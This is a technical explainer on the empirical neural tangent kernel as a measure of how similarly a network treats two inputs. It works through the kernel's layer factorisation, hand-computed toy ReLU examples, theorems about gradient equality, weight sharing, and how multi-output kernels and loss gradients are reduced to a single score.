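# The empirical neural tangent kernel as a measure of how similarly a network treats two inputs

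## What does it mean for a network to treat two inputs as similar?

The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) measures how similarly a given neural network treats two inputs. Computing it involves taking the derivative of the network's output on each input with respect to every parameter, multiplying the two lists of derivatives entry by entry, and adding up the products. A large positive total means that adjusting the parameters in the direction that most quickly raises the output on one input also raises it on the other. Theorists introduced the kernel in 2018 to describe how networks train, and researchers have since applied it to trained networks, for instance to look for the features a network has learned. Because the kernel is defined only in terms of outputs and their derivatives, a high value does not by itself show that the network handles both inputs by the same internal mechanism.

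### Parameters, gradients and kernels

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. Given an input $x$, such as an image or a sentence, the network computes an output $f_\theta(x)$. The output is easiest to think of as one number, such as the score an image classifier gives to the class "cat". Most real networks have many outputs, and the kernel is then a small matrix for each pair of inputs.

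Training changes a network's parameters to reduce its loss. The loss function measures how far the output is from the correct label as a single number, commonly the squared difference between them. The training procedure, gradient descent, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of the move. Each step usually uses one example or a small batch.

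The derivative of the output with respect to one parameter is the rate at which the output changes when only that parameter changes. The parameter gradient, $\nabla_\theta f(x)$, is the list of these derivatives for all parameters, so a network with 100 million parameters has a gradient with 100 million entries for every input. The inner product of two gradients is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It depends on both their magnitudes and how closely their directions agree. Dividing it by the product of the magnitudes gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions.

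A kernel is a function that takes two examples and returns a similarity score. In 1998 Jaakkola and Haussler, in *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers*, gave a plain account of what such scores are for. A kernel classifier labels a new example by a weighted vote of the training examples, and each vote counts for more the higher its kernel value with the new example. Whoever picks the kernel therefore decides in advance which examples count as alike. Every valid kernel is also an inner product of feature vectors, that is, of some list of numbers attached to each example. In the eNTK that list is the parameter gradient:

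$$K_\theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The word "empirical" distinguishes this quantity from an idealised version for infinitely wide networks. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) use the term for the kernel of a finite network, whose values depend on the parameters' random initial values and on the stage of training. The initial kernel is the eNTK before training, and the after kernel is the eNTK after training.

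### Distance, activations and response

The crudest way to measure the distance between two images is to compare them pixel by pixel. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) object that a barely noticeable shift or rotation can greatly increase this distance, and that the distance doesn't indicate whether two images show the same kind of object. Pixel distance also doesn't depend on the network.

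To measure activation similarity, one feeds both inputs through a network, records the activity of the neurons at some intermediate layer and compares the two records. Image researchers often do this with a standard network trained for classification, and the resulting distances do reflect content. Charpiat and colleagues object that the choice of layer is arbitrary, as is any recipe for combining layers. They also object that the standard network is usually not the one under study, so the distances describe how a different network treats the inputs. Using activations from the network under study fixes this second problem, but the choice of layer remains arbitrary.

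The remaining option is to change the parameters and compare how the two outputs respond. If a change that moves the output on $x$ also moves the output on $x'$, the network treats the two inputs as similar at its current parameters. This doesn't require choosing a layer, because it uses every parameter. The eNTK takes this approach, as does *The Loss Kernel* (2025), which compares inputs by their shared sensitivity to parameter changes that keep the overall loss low.

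Comparing outputs is not enough to tell whether a network treats two inputs as similar because, as Charpiat and colleagues point out, the same output can arise for different reasons. A classifier might score one photograph highly for "dog" because of the animal's shape and another because of the lawn behind it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) provides quantitative evidence of this in language models. The researchers studied circuits, which are subgraphs of a network's components that reproduce its behaviour on a set of inputs when everything else is ablated (here, by substituting the activity that a contrasting prompt produces). They wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter of the prompts but not the task itself. They found a separate circuit for each variant in three language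 models, then tested each circuit on the other variants of the same task.

Each circuit worked on the other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs one circuit transferred and the other did not, and in 7 neither did. One of the larger gaps came from prompts that list objects in boxes and then ask what a given box holds. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object recovered 0.93 of the full model's behaviour on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The models perform these tasks with reasonable accuracy, so correct answers to what a person would call the same question can depend on partly different computations, and comparing the outputs would not reveal this. The 86 one-way pairs are ambiguous, as Rai and colleagues acknowledge, because one mechanism (the part of the computation that causally produces the output) may contain the other.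 The 7 two-way failures are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

### How far a change on one input carries over to another

The step from "disturb the parameters" to a formula takes a few lines, and Charpiat and colleagues give it in the form most useful here. Suppose one wants to raise the output on $x$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. For a small parameter step $\delta$, the output changes by approximately $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\delta$. Many steps would produce the required change. The shortest one points along the gradient itself, because any sideways component adds length and, to first order, does nothing to $f(x)$. That fixes the step:

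$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\theta f(x)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta f(x)\rVert^2}.$$

The same step also moves the output on the other input. Putting $\delta$ into the first-order expansion of $f(x')$ gives

$$f_{\theta+\delta}(x') - f_\theta(x') \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')}{\lVert\nabla_\theta f(x)\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction, whose numerator is the eNTK, is the influence of $x$ over $x'$. When it is 1, both outputs change by the same amount in the same direction. When it is 0, the output on $x'$ does not change, and when it is negative, the output on $x'$ moves in the opposite direction to the output on $x$.

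Changing a network's output on one input can affect its output on a second input more than the reverse. For example, a network with two parameters might have gradient (1, 0) on $x$ and (3, 4) on $x'$. The inner product is 3 and the squared lengths are 1 and 25, so raising the output on $x$ by a small amount raises the output on $x'$ by three times as much, while raising the output on $x'$ raises the output on $x$ by only 0.12 times as much. In general, the output on an input with a long gradient changes easily when the network is updated on other inputs, but updating the network on that input changes the other outputs rather little. The inner product, which is the eNTK, and the cosine, which is the normalised kernel, are both symmetric. In this example the cosine is 0.6. Charpiat and colleagues favour the cosine for its fixed range, and they prove results about what a value of exactly 1 implies.

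Ordinary training steps fit the same scheme with one extra factor. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, asked how an update on one labelled example changes the prediction on another. With learning rate $\eta$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$, the change on $x'$ is approximately

$$-\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f(x)}\,K_\theta(x,x').$$

The middle factor depends on the label of $x$ and on how wrong the network currently is about $x$, while the kernel depends on neither. Some methods compare gradients of the loss instead of the output, so their similarity measure combines the kernel with this factor. Under squared loss, an example that the network fits perfectly has a loss gradient of zero, whatever its output gradient is. Charpiat and colleagues add that when labels are noisy, the noise largely determines the directions of the loss gradients that remain at the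 end of training.

He and Su tested whether a real network's response to an update follows the similarity between inputs. They trained small networks on synthetic points lying on curved surfaces and compared the distance between two points along the surface with the ratio of their prediction changes after an update on one of them. In networks with standard ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the correlations were -0.97 and -0.92 on two datasets, so the response fell steadily with distance. In networks of the same size with purely linear units, the correlations were -0.48 and -0.14. Training cannot change the ratio in He and Su's two-layer linear network, because it reduces to a fixed formula in the raw inputs.

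*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives an example with handwritten digits. After one update on an image of a 4, using a large learning rate to make the effect easy to see, the network's predictions for an image of a 9 shifted noticeably towards the class "4", while those for an image of a 0 hardly moved. Fours look more like nines than like zeros, and Ren remarks that the kernel usually agrees with human perception in this way. This agreement is encouraging, but pixel distance might well have given the same ranking, so the example cannot show that the kernel reflects a shared mechanism.

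### Where the kernel came from

Comparing examples by their gradients is older than deep learning. Jaakkola and Haussler worked with probability models of data such as DNA and protein sequences, which were awkward for the classifiers of the time because they vary in length. They used the gradient of the log-probability that a model gives to an example, called the Fisher score, as the example's feature vector. Their Fisher kernel is an inner product of two Fisher scores with a correcting matrix between them, which makes the result independent of how the model is parameterized. They also proposed dropping the matrix, and did so for protein models with several thousand parameters. Without the matrix, the kernel has the same formula as the eNTK, with log-probability as the output.

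One of their experiments illustrates why equal outputs are weak evidence that a model treats two inputs as similar. To recognise certain boundaries in genes, they deliberately chose the poorest model they could, one that gives every DNA fragment of 25 letters the same probability. Although the model's outputs are the same for all fragments, its gradients differ, and a classifier built on them beat two better probability models. For this model, the inner product of two gradients is, up to scale and a constant, the number of positions at which the two fragments have the same letter. So gradients can separate inputs even when the model has learned nothing, and the similarity they then measure is a property of the inputs and the model's layout.

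Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, arrived at the inner product and named it while studying how a network's whole input-output function changes during gradient descent. They found that the output on any input changes at a rate given by a sum over the training examples, where each term is the example's current error times its kernel value with that input. Charpiat and colleagues arrived at the same inner product while trying to explain a practical result. They had trained a network to align satellite images with building maps, using badly aligned maps as labels, and the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5, far better than the labels themselves. They explained this by proposing that the network averages the noise over similar examples, and to test the explanation they needed to count the examples that the network treats as similar. Their use of the kernel is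 the closest to the question of mechanism because it concerns a trained network and individual pairs of inputs.

### Very wide networks and the lazy regime

Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, its initial kernel converges to a fixed formula that depends only on the depth, the type of unit and the spread of the starting parameters. They also proved that, in this limit, the kernel stays constant throughout training. Each neuron's activity changes less as the layers widen, but together these small changes are still enough to fit the data. In networks of finite width, the initial kernel is random and changes during training. When Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks for 200 steps, the kernel grew visibly at a width of 500 neurons and stayed almost fixed at 10,000.

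A constant kernel means constant gradients, and a network with constant gradients is a linear function of its parameters. Lee and colleagues showed that a wide enough network trains like its first-order expansion around the starting point. They proved that the kernel's relative change shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width, and in their experiments it shrank closer to one over the width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behaviour lazy training and attributed it to scale. If a model's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant, tiny parameter changes are enough to fit the labels, so the gradients barely change. Increasing the width is one way to produce lazy training, which can occur in almost any smooth model.

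The same researchers doubted that successful networks train this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their two widened image networks reached 89.7% and 91.0% accuracy with normal training, but 61.7% and 56.7% when forced into the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%, which is still well below the results of normal training.

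*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) reports that theorists define feature learning, the opposite of lazy training, by the kernel changing during training. In the infinite-width limit, the architecture and the initialization distribution determine which inputs the network treats as similar before it sees any labels, so a high kernel value in that limit cannot be evidence of a mechanism that training built. Zhao (2026) similarly argues in *From Approximation to Emergence* that if a network improves because its hidden features rotate, specialise or come to ignore irrelevant variation, a fixed kernel is not a complete model of that network.

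The kernel to examine is therefore the after kernel, and the infinite-width theorems are of little help in studying it. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) proposes that the kernel's leading directions in trained networks align with the features those networks have learned, and uses these directions to look for grammatical features in the small language model Gemma-3-270M. The paper presents this alignment as an empirical conjecture that existing theory does not cover.

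## What does the inner product of two gradients count?

The eNTK of a large network adds up billions of products, one for each parameter. Within a layer, the derivative for each weight is the activation that the weight multiplies times the effect that the neuron it feeds has on the network's output. A layer's share of the kernel therefore factors into two comparisons between the inputs, one of the activations entering the layer and one of how the layer's neurons affect the output.

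### The contribution of one layer

In a fully connected layer, every neuron reads every incoming activation. Call the list of incoming activations $a$. Neuron $j$ computes the weighted sum $s_j = \sum_i W_{ji}a_i + c_j$, where $c_j$ is its bias, a parameter that it adds whatever the input. Raising the weight $W_{ji}$ raises $s_j$ at the rate $a_i$, and raising $s_j$ changes the network's output at some rate $d_j = \partial f/\partial s_j$. Multiplying the two rates gives

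$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_{ji}} = d_j\,a_i.$$

The list $d$ is called the backpropagated signal because backpropagation, the standard algorithm for gradients, computes it for each layer by working from the output back towards the input. The table of products $d_j a_i$ is the outer product of $d$ and $a$. A layer with 1,000 incoming activations and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, but the 2,000 numbers in $a$ and $d$ determine all their derivatives.

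A second input produces its own lists $a'$ and $d'$ at the same layer. Multiplying matching derivatives and adding them up gives

$$\sum_{j,i}(d_j a_i)(d'_j a'_i) = (a\cdot a')(d\cdot d').$$

A bias acts like a weight on an activation that always equals 1, so the biases contribute a further $d\cdot d'$. Summing over the layers, numbered by $l$, gives the whole kernel of a fully connected network:

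$$K_\theta(x,x') = \sum_l (a_l\cdot a'_l + 1)(d_l\cdot d'_l).$$

$a\cdot a'$ is the activation similarity of the two inputs at that layer, and $d\cdot d'$ is high when the same neurons push the output in the same direction for both. Gordo, Gaidon and Perronnin (2015) derived this factorisation for image classifiers in *Deep Fishing*, three years before the kernel got its current name, and pointed out that a high value requires both similarities. Without biases, the cosine between two inputs' gradients at a layer is the cosine between $a$ and $a'$ times the cosine between $d$ and $d'$, so cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.09.

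Gordo and colleagues also tested whether the signal adds useful information to the activations. They took networks already trained to classify images, computed the gradients of the fully connected layers for new photographs, and trained simple classifiers on these gradients. On two standard photograph collections, the gradients gave consistently better results than the activations alone. These were loss gradients, computed with an artificial label that gives every class the same probability, so the signal came from the network's predicted probabilities. The improvement indicates that $d$ holds information about what an image shows, but it doesn't establish that images with similar gradients share a mechanism.

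If a network's single output is a weighted sum of the last hidden activations, then $d$ is 1 for every input, and the output weights contribute only the activation similarity, $a\cdot a'$. If there are several outputs, each has its own row of weights in the last layer, so that layer contributes $a\cdot a'$ when comparing gradients of the same output on two inputs, and zero when comparing gradients of different outputs.

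*ResRL* (2026) proves the factorisation for the output layer of a language model, where $d$ contains the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of each possible next token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The loss gradients at two positions in a text can have a negative inner product even when the activations are nearly identical, if reducing the loss requires opposite changes to the scores.

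Charpiat and colleagues rewrote the kernel as a weighted sum over all activations in the network, where each term multiplies an activation's value on one input by its value on the other. The weight on each activation is the $d\cdot d'$ of the neurons that take it as input, so it depends on the pair of inputs. The kernel therefore combines layers using the network's derivatives instead of an arbitrary rule. However, the balance between layers still shifts when a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the network's function unchanged.

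ReLU outputs are never negative, so $a\cdot a'$ is never negative in the layers that take them as input. Such a layer lowers the kernel only if $d\cdot d'$ is negative. This may partly explain why Charpiat and colleagues very rarely found negative cosines in practice. It also means that a modest positive cosine is weak evidence of similarity unless one knows the cosines between unrelated inputs in the same network.

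Layers differ in how well they distinguish inputs. In *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2021) proved that in deep, fully connected ReLU networks with random weights, $a\cdot a'$ gradually loses information about the inputs as layers get farther from the input, and $d\cdot d'$ does the same as layers get farther from the output. Only layers somewhere between the ends keep a useful amount of information in both factors.

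They used this to explain why, in trained networks, the part of the kernel that comes from some middle layers matches the class labels best. The proof applies to networks before training. The evidence for trained networks is experimental, and the experiments fitted the prediction well. If the explanation is right, a single kernel value for the whole network combines layers that separate two inputs clearly with layers that hardly separate them.

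### A network with two routes

A network small enough to work out by hand makes the two factors concrete. It takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

$$f(x) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

The network has two hidden units. The first has incoming weights (1, 0), so it depends only on $x_1$. The second has incoming weights (0, 1), so it depends only on $x_2$. Both output weights are 1 and the output bias $b$ is 0. All seven parameters are trainable, including the two hidden weights that are currently zero. The slope of a ReLU at 0 is a matter of convention, and we set it to 0.

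Consider the inputs A = (2, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 2) and D = (1, 1). The outputs on A, C and D are all 2, and the output on B is 1. On A only the first unit is active, so the signal is $d$ = (1, 0). With the four hidden weights listed first, then the two output weights and then the bias, the parameter gradient on A is (2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 1), which has length 3. The same steps for the other inputs give these values:

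| Pair | Hidden weights, $(a\cdot a')(d\cdot d')$ | Output weights | Output bias | eNTK | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.96 |
| A and C | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| A and D | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.63 |

In this network, the kernel depends mainly on which units two inputs use and very little on whether their outputs agree. A and C have the same output but use different units, so they share only the output bias $b$ and their cosine is close to zero. The smallest parameter step that raises the output on A by 0.09 raises the output on C by only 0.01, all of it through $b$. The same step raises the output on D by 0.05, because D uses both units, including the one A uses. A and B have different outputs but the highest cosine of the three pairs, because both use only the first unit.

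The unnormalised kernel is 5 for the pair A and B and also for the pair A and D. The cosine is lower for A and D because D's gradient is longer than B's, and part of it belongs to a unit that A does not use.

### Shared paths

Routes can also be defined precisely in deeper ReLU networks. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, treat each ReLU as a gate that is open when its input is positive and closed otherwise. A path runs from one entry of the input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output, and it is active when all the gates along it are open. Each active path contributes the product of its input entry and all the weights along it, and the network's output is the sum of these contributions.

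They then defined a similarity based on these paths, the neural path kernel. It is the inner product of the two inputs, multiplied by the number of paths from any one input entry that are active on both inputs. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that this number can be found by counting the units active on both inputs in each hidden layer and multiplying the counts. Small differences in which units are active therefore compound with depth. Suppose each layer has 100 units, of which 50 are active on each input and 25 on both. The two inputs then share half of their active units in each layer, but only one sixteenth of their active paths through four layers.

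The eNTK differs from this count because different paths that share a weight also contribute to it. Lakshminarayanan and Singh showed that it combines the path features with a second matrix that depends only on the current weights. The two kernels become proportional in the idealised case where the gates are fixed in advance, the weights are random and independent of the gates, and the layers are infinitely wide. For a network with one hidden layer, in the setting of *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations* (2025), the kernel depends on the inner product of the inputs and the number of hidden units active on both. The hidden-weight column of the table above follows this rule exactly. For example, A and D have inner product 2 and share one active unit, which gives 2 × 1 = 2.

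Lakshminarayanan and Singh also tested whether the changes training makes to the gates affect accuracy. They copied the gates from one network into a second, froze them and trained only the second network's weights, on image datasets including CIFAR-10. With gates taken from late in training, the second network did about as well on new images as an ordinary ReLU network. With gates from early in training, it did worse than a fixed kernel computed for infinite width. This suggests that much of what those networks learned was in which units were active on which inputs, and the after kernel depends on this through $d\cdot d'$. But the experiment measured accuracy over whole datasets, so it doesn't show how informative the shared paths are about any particular pair. Units with smooth activation functions have no strict open and closed states, so for them the count becomes a weighted sum.

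### What a cosine of exactly 1 implies

Charpiat and colleagues proved three results about inputs whose gradients agree perfectly. Their Theorem 1 covers networks with one output, where the last layer is linear and shares no parameters, or is such a layer followed by a standard function such as a sigmoid. In these networks, equal gradients imply equal outputs:

$$\nabla_\theta f(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x') \;\Rightarrow\; f_\theta(x) = f_\theta(x').$$

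If the last layer is linear, two inputs with equal gradients have equal outputs. The derivative of the output with respect to a last-layer weight is the activation that the weight multiplies. Equal gradients therefore mean that the same activations enter the last layer, where the same weights turn them into the same output.

Corollary 1 replaces equal gradients with a cosine of 1. A cosine of 1 means only that one gradient is a positive multiple of the other. But the derivative with respect to the output bias is 1 on every input, so the multiple must be 1 and the gradients are equal.

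This step depends on the bias. If one deletes $b$ from the small network above, the gradient on A becomes twice the gradient on B, so their cosine is 1 even though the outputs are still 2 and 1. The same happens in any ReLU network without biases, because doubling the input doubles the output and every entry of the parameter gradient.

Theorem 2 is the result closest to a statement about mechanisms. In a network where no two connections share a weight, equal gradients imply equal "useful activities". An activity is useful if a small change to it would change the output. This excludes activations that the network multiplies by zero, negative values about to enter a ReLU, and activations whose effects on the output cancel out. In the proof, for a neuron that affects the output, the derivative with respect to an incoming weight is $d_j a_i$ and the derivative with respect to its bias is $d_j$,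 so dividing the first by the second gives the activation $a_i$. If both derivatives are the same for two inputs, the activation is too. Without biases, only the product $d_j a_i$ is available, and doubling $a_i$ while halving $d_j$ would leave it unchanged.

If every activity that affects the output is the same on two inputs, it is hard to see how the mechanism could differ. But distinct inputs almost never meet this condition. In a fully connected network with biases, the same division also recovers the entries of the input. Any first-layer neuron with a nonzero signal is enough to recover every entry, including those that don't affect the output. Two inputs with equal gradients are therefore identical, except in the degenerate case where no first-layer neuron affects the output.

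The converse of Theorem 2 is false. The inputs (1, −0.1) and (1, −3) give a counterexample in the small network. On both, the first hidden unit has activation 1, the second has activation 0 and the output is 1. The network's useful activities are identical, since $x_2$ is negative on both inputs and a small enough change to it does not affect the output. But the cosine is only 0.55, because the weight from $x_2$ to the first unit is zero but has derivative −0.1 on the first input and −3 on the second. The kernel therefore also reflects connections that the present computation does not use.

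In practice researchers work with cosines below 1. Charpiat and colleagues themselves suggest counting inputs with a cosine of at least 0.9 as neighbours. None of the three results says anything about a cosine of 0.9. Elsewhere in the same paper they do state a bound on the difference between outputs, which they say holds under mild hypotheses. Writing $k$ for the cosine, it is

$$|f_\theta(x) - f_\theta(x')| \le \sqrt{2}\,C\sqrt{1-k}.$$

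At $k$ = 0.9 the right-hand side is about $0.45\,C$. The constant $C$ depends on the network, and the paper gives no value for it, so the cosine alone does not give a numerical bound. $C$ can also be very large. In the small network, the inputs (10, 0) and (20, 0) have a cosine of 0.9994 and outputs of 10 and 20, so $C$ must be at least about 280. The required $C$ grows without limit for larger inputs along the same line, so the bound can hold only over a restricted range of inputs.

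The bound also concerns only outputs, and a high cosine can be weak evidence about activities. For example, we can add a third input number to the small network, along with ten hidden units that each receive it with weight 1 and feed the output with weight 1. Setting the third number to 10 in both A and C raises their cosine from 0.11 to 0.93. The ten new units behave identically on both inputs and dominate the sum, while the two original routes are as separate as before. Whether A and C share a mechanism depends on whether we are asking about the whole output or only the part that $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce.

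### Networks that reuse their weights

Theorem 2 excludes networks that use the same weight in several places, which rules out most image and language models. A convolutional network applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of an image. A language model applies the same layers to every token. The derivative with respect to a shared weight is the sum of the derivatives from each place the network uses it, and summing loses information about the individual derivatives.

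A convolutional network can compute the same function, $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, with three parameters instead of seven. It applies a single filter weight of 1 to $x_1$ and to $x_2$, multiplies the sum of the two results by an output weight of 1, and adds the bias $b$. The gradient is now (2, 2, 1) on each of A, C and D, so all three cosines between these inputs are 1. Two of them were 0.11 and 0.63 in the seven-parameter network, even though the two networks have the same output on every input. The hidden activations on A, C and D are still (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), so the conclusion of Theorem 2 fails.

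For A and C the new value is arguably right, because one filter does the same job at two positions and a convolution is meant to treat positions alike. The match between A and D is harder to defend, since it arises because one strong response has the same total as two weak ones. Giving the filter its own bias would lower the cosine of A and D slightly, to 0.96, because the derivative with respect to that bias is proportional to the number of active positions. The cosine of A and C would stay at 1.

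Charpiat and colleagues explain that, in general, similar gradients in a convolutional network no longer imply similar first-layer activations, only similar averages of them over the image, with each position weighted by its effect on the output. They consider this desirable because any invariance built into the network should appear in a measure of how the network treats inputs. That is a fair defence of the kernel as a measure of similarity, but it leaves the kernel as weaker evidence about mechanisms, because even a perfect match guarantees only that the weighted averages agree.

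Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, wrote the sum out for networks with one hidden layer that average over positions. Let $x_i$ be the patch of the input at position $i$, let $n$ be the number of patches, and let $K^{\mathrm{FC}}$ be the kernel of a small fully connected network that reads one patch. Then the convolutional kernel is

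$$K^{\mathrm{CN}}(x,x') = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} K^{\mathrm{FC}}(x_i,x'_j).$$

A convolutional network's kernel contains a term for every pair of patches, one from each input. A locally connected network also reads patches but has separate weights at each position, so its kernel contains only the $n$ terms where the positions match. Both results were stated for infinitely wide networks at initialization, but the derivation of the convolutional formula holds at any width and for any weights, so it also applies to the after kernel.

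How much the extra terms matter for learning depends on what one measures. Favero and colleagues used both kernels to learn functions that are sums of contributions from local patches, and estimated how fast the error falls as the training set grows. The exponent of that decline depended on the patch size but not on whether weights were shared. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, found a large benefit from weight sharing when networks learn from a stream of fresh examples labelled by a convolutional network. If the contents of different positions are uncorrelated, sharing weights speeds up learning by a factor exactly equal to the number of positions. Correlations between positions, which natural images have, can reduce this advantage. The two findings are compatible because a constant factor in speed does not change the exponent.

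In language models the positions are tokens. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) derives the inner product of two loss gradients at a linear layer for texts of $T$ tokens each, and the same algebra holds for output gradients:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{u=1}^{T}(a_t\cdot a'_u)(d_t\cdot d'_u).$$

Two texts of 1,000 tokens each give a million terms at each layer. A high total can come from a few pairs of tokens that match closely or from many that match weakly, and negative terms can cancel positive ones.

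Comparing single tokens instead of whole texts removes only part of this problem. *AlphaToken* (2026) writes each token's gradient at a layer as one outer product, so the inner product of two tokens' gradients is again $(a\cdot a')(d\cdot d')$. This formula includes only the contribution from each token's own position. A model's prediction at one position also depends on earlier tokens through attention, the operation that moves information between positions, so in the lower layers those earlier positions add their own outer products to the gradient.

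We can break the total down by token pair. One method in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* builds two tables with an entry for every pair of tokens, one for $a_t\cdot a'_u$ and one for $d_t\cdot d'_u$, then multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. Keeping the products instead of only their sum would show which tokens in the two texts account for a high value at that layer.

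## Which version of the kernel should be computed, and at what cost?

A network with $C$ outputs has $C$ parameter gradients for every input, so comparing two inputs produces a $C$-by-$C$ matrix with the entries

$$K^{ij}_\theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f^i(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f^j(x').$$

For each pair of inputs, the empirical neural tangent kernel is a matrix with one entry for every pair of network outputs. An image classifier with ten classes therefore has 100 entries per pair of inputs. Gemma-3-270M scores 262,144 possible next tokens, so its matrix has nearly 69 billion. Reducing the matrix to one similarity score discards information, and two reasonable ways of reducing it can give opposite answers.

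### Reducing the matrix to one number

A classifier usually outputs logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The simplest reduction keeps only the entry for a single class, $K^{cc}$. The trace adds up all $C$ diagonal entries. It covers every class but discards the off-diagonal entries, which show, for example, whether raising the "cat" score on one image lowers the "dog" score on another. The sum-of-logits kernel uses the gradient of the summed logits, which is the same as adding up every entry of the matrix, so positive and negative entries can cancel.

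The flattened kernel discards nothing, because it treats every combination of an input and an output as a separate item. For $N$ inputs and $C$ outputs, it is an $NC$-by-$NC$ matrix. This matrix is useful for finding patterns across a whole dataset, but it doesn't give a single score for each pair of inputs.

Charpiat and colleagues use a normalised trace:

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[K_\theta(x,x)^{-1/2}\,K_\theta(x,x')\,K_\theta(x',x')^{-1/2}\right].$$

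It lies between -1 and 1, and it is close to 1 only when the rescaled matrix in the brackets is close to the identity. In that case, after rescaling, a change in any output on one input carries over to the same output on the other input and to no other. A low value does not show which outputs are responsible. The rescaling also gives every direction in output space the same weight, including directions in which the outputs hardly move.

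A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a network with two classes and three parameters has these gradients on the inputs E, F and G:

| Input | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Sum of logits | Logit 1 minus logit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (1, 1, 0) | (-1, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| F | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, -1) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| G | (1, 0, 1) | (-1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 0) |

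The cosine for either class is 0.5 between E and F and also between E and G. Both normalised forms of the trace also give 0.5, so none of these reductions distinguishes the two pairs. With the sum of the logits, the cosine is 1 between E and F and 0 between E and G, and with the difference between the logits, these values are swapped.

Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. The sum-of-logits kernel therefore rates E and G as unrelated even though they share everything that decides between the classes. The difference between two logits is a better output for studying a particular decision. For tasks with many classes, Charpiat and colleagues suggest a similar approach, which subtracts the output for a randomly drawn wrong class from the output for the right class. This needs only one gradient per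 input, but the score then concerns only those two classes.

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide some experimental evidence on the choice in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*. They trained a linear classifier on each kernel, using the same labelled data as the network. They then ranked test inputs by the probability each model gave the correct class, and measured the rank correlation between each classifier's ranking and the network's, where 1 means the same order.

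For the image network ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a compressed trace kernel reached 0.74 and a compressed sum-of-logits kernel reached 0.41. The gap was smaller for the language model BERT on a two-class grammar task (0.80 against 0.72). On images with a planted yellow square, the sum-of-logits kernel did better (0.67 against 0.42), so the trace kernel is not always the better choice.

### Output gradients and loss gradients

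Comparing loss gradients gives one score directly, because the loss is a single number however many outputs the network has. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the output gradients. The weight on output $i$ is $\delta_i$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, which we can call the output error. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this identity to show that loss gradients never leave the space that the output gradients span. Applied to two inputs, it gives

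$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x') = \sum_{i,j}\delta_i(x)\,K^{ij}_\theta(x,x')\,\delta_j(x').$$

Loss-gradient similarity is therefore the kernel weighted by the errors on both inputs. Take A = (2, 0) and B = (1, 0) from the small two-route network, which use the same hidden unit and have a kernel value of 5 and a cosine of 0.96. The outputs are 2 and 1. With half the squared difference as the loss, each error is the output minus the label:

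- Labels 1 and 2 give errors of 1 and -1, so the similarity is 1 × 5 × (-1) = -5.
- Labels 1.99 and 0.99 give errors of 0.01 and 0.01, so the similarity is 0.01 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

The network computes its outputs in the same way in both cases, and only the labels differ. Dividing by the gradient lengths brings the value for the nearly correct labels back to 0.96, but the value for the opposed errors becomes -0.96, because normalising removes the size of the errors but not their direction. In a network with many outputs, two inputs that share a computation can have a value close to 0 if their errors concern different classes.

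*Spectral Reach* (2026) separates out a loss-magnitude factor, which for two batches of data is the product of the lengths of their loss gradients with respect to the outputs. Removing this factor corrects for confident examples but not for opposed errors.

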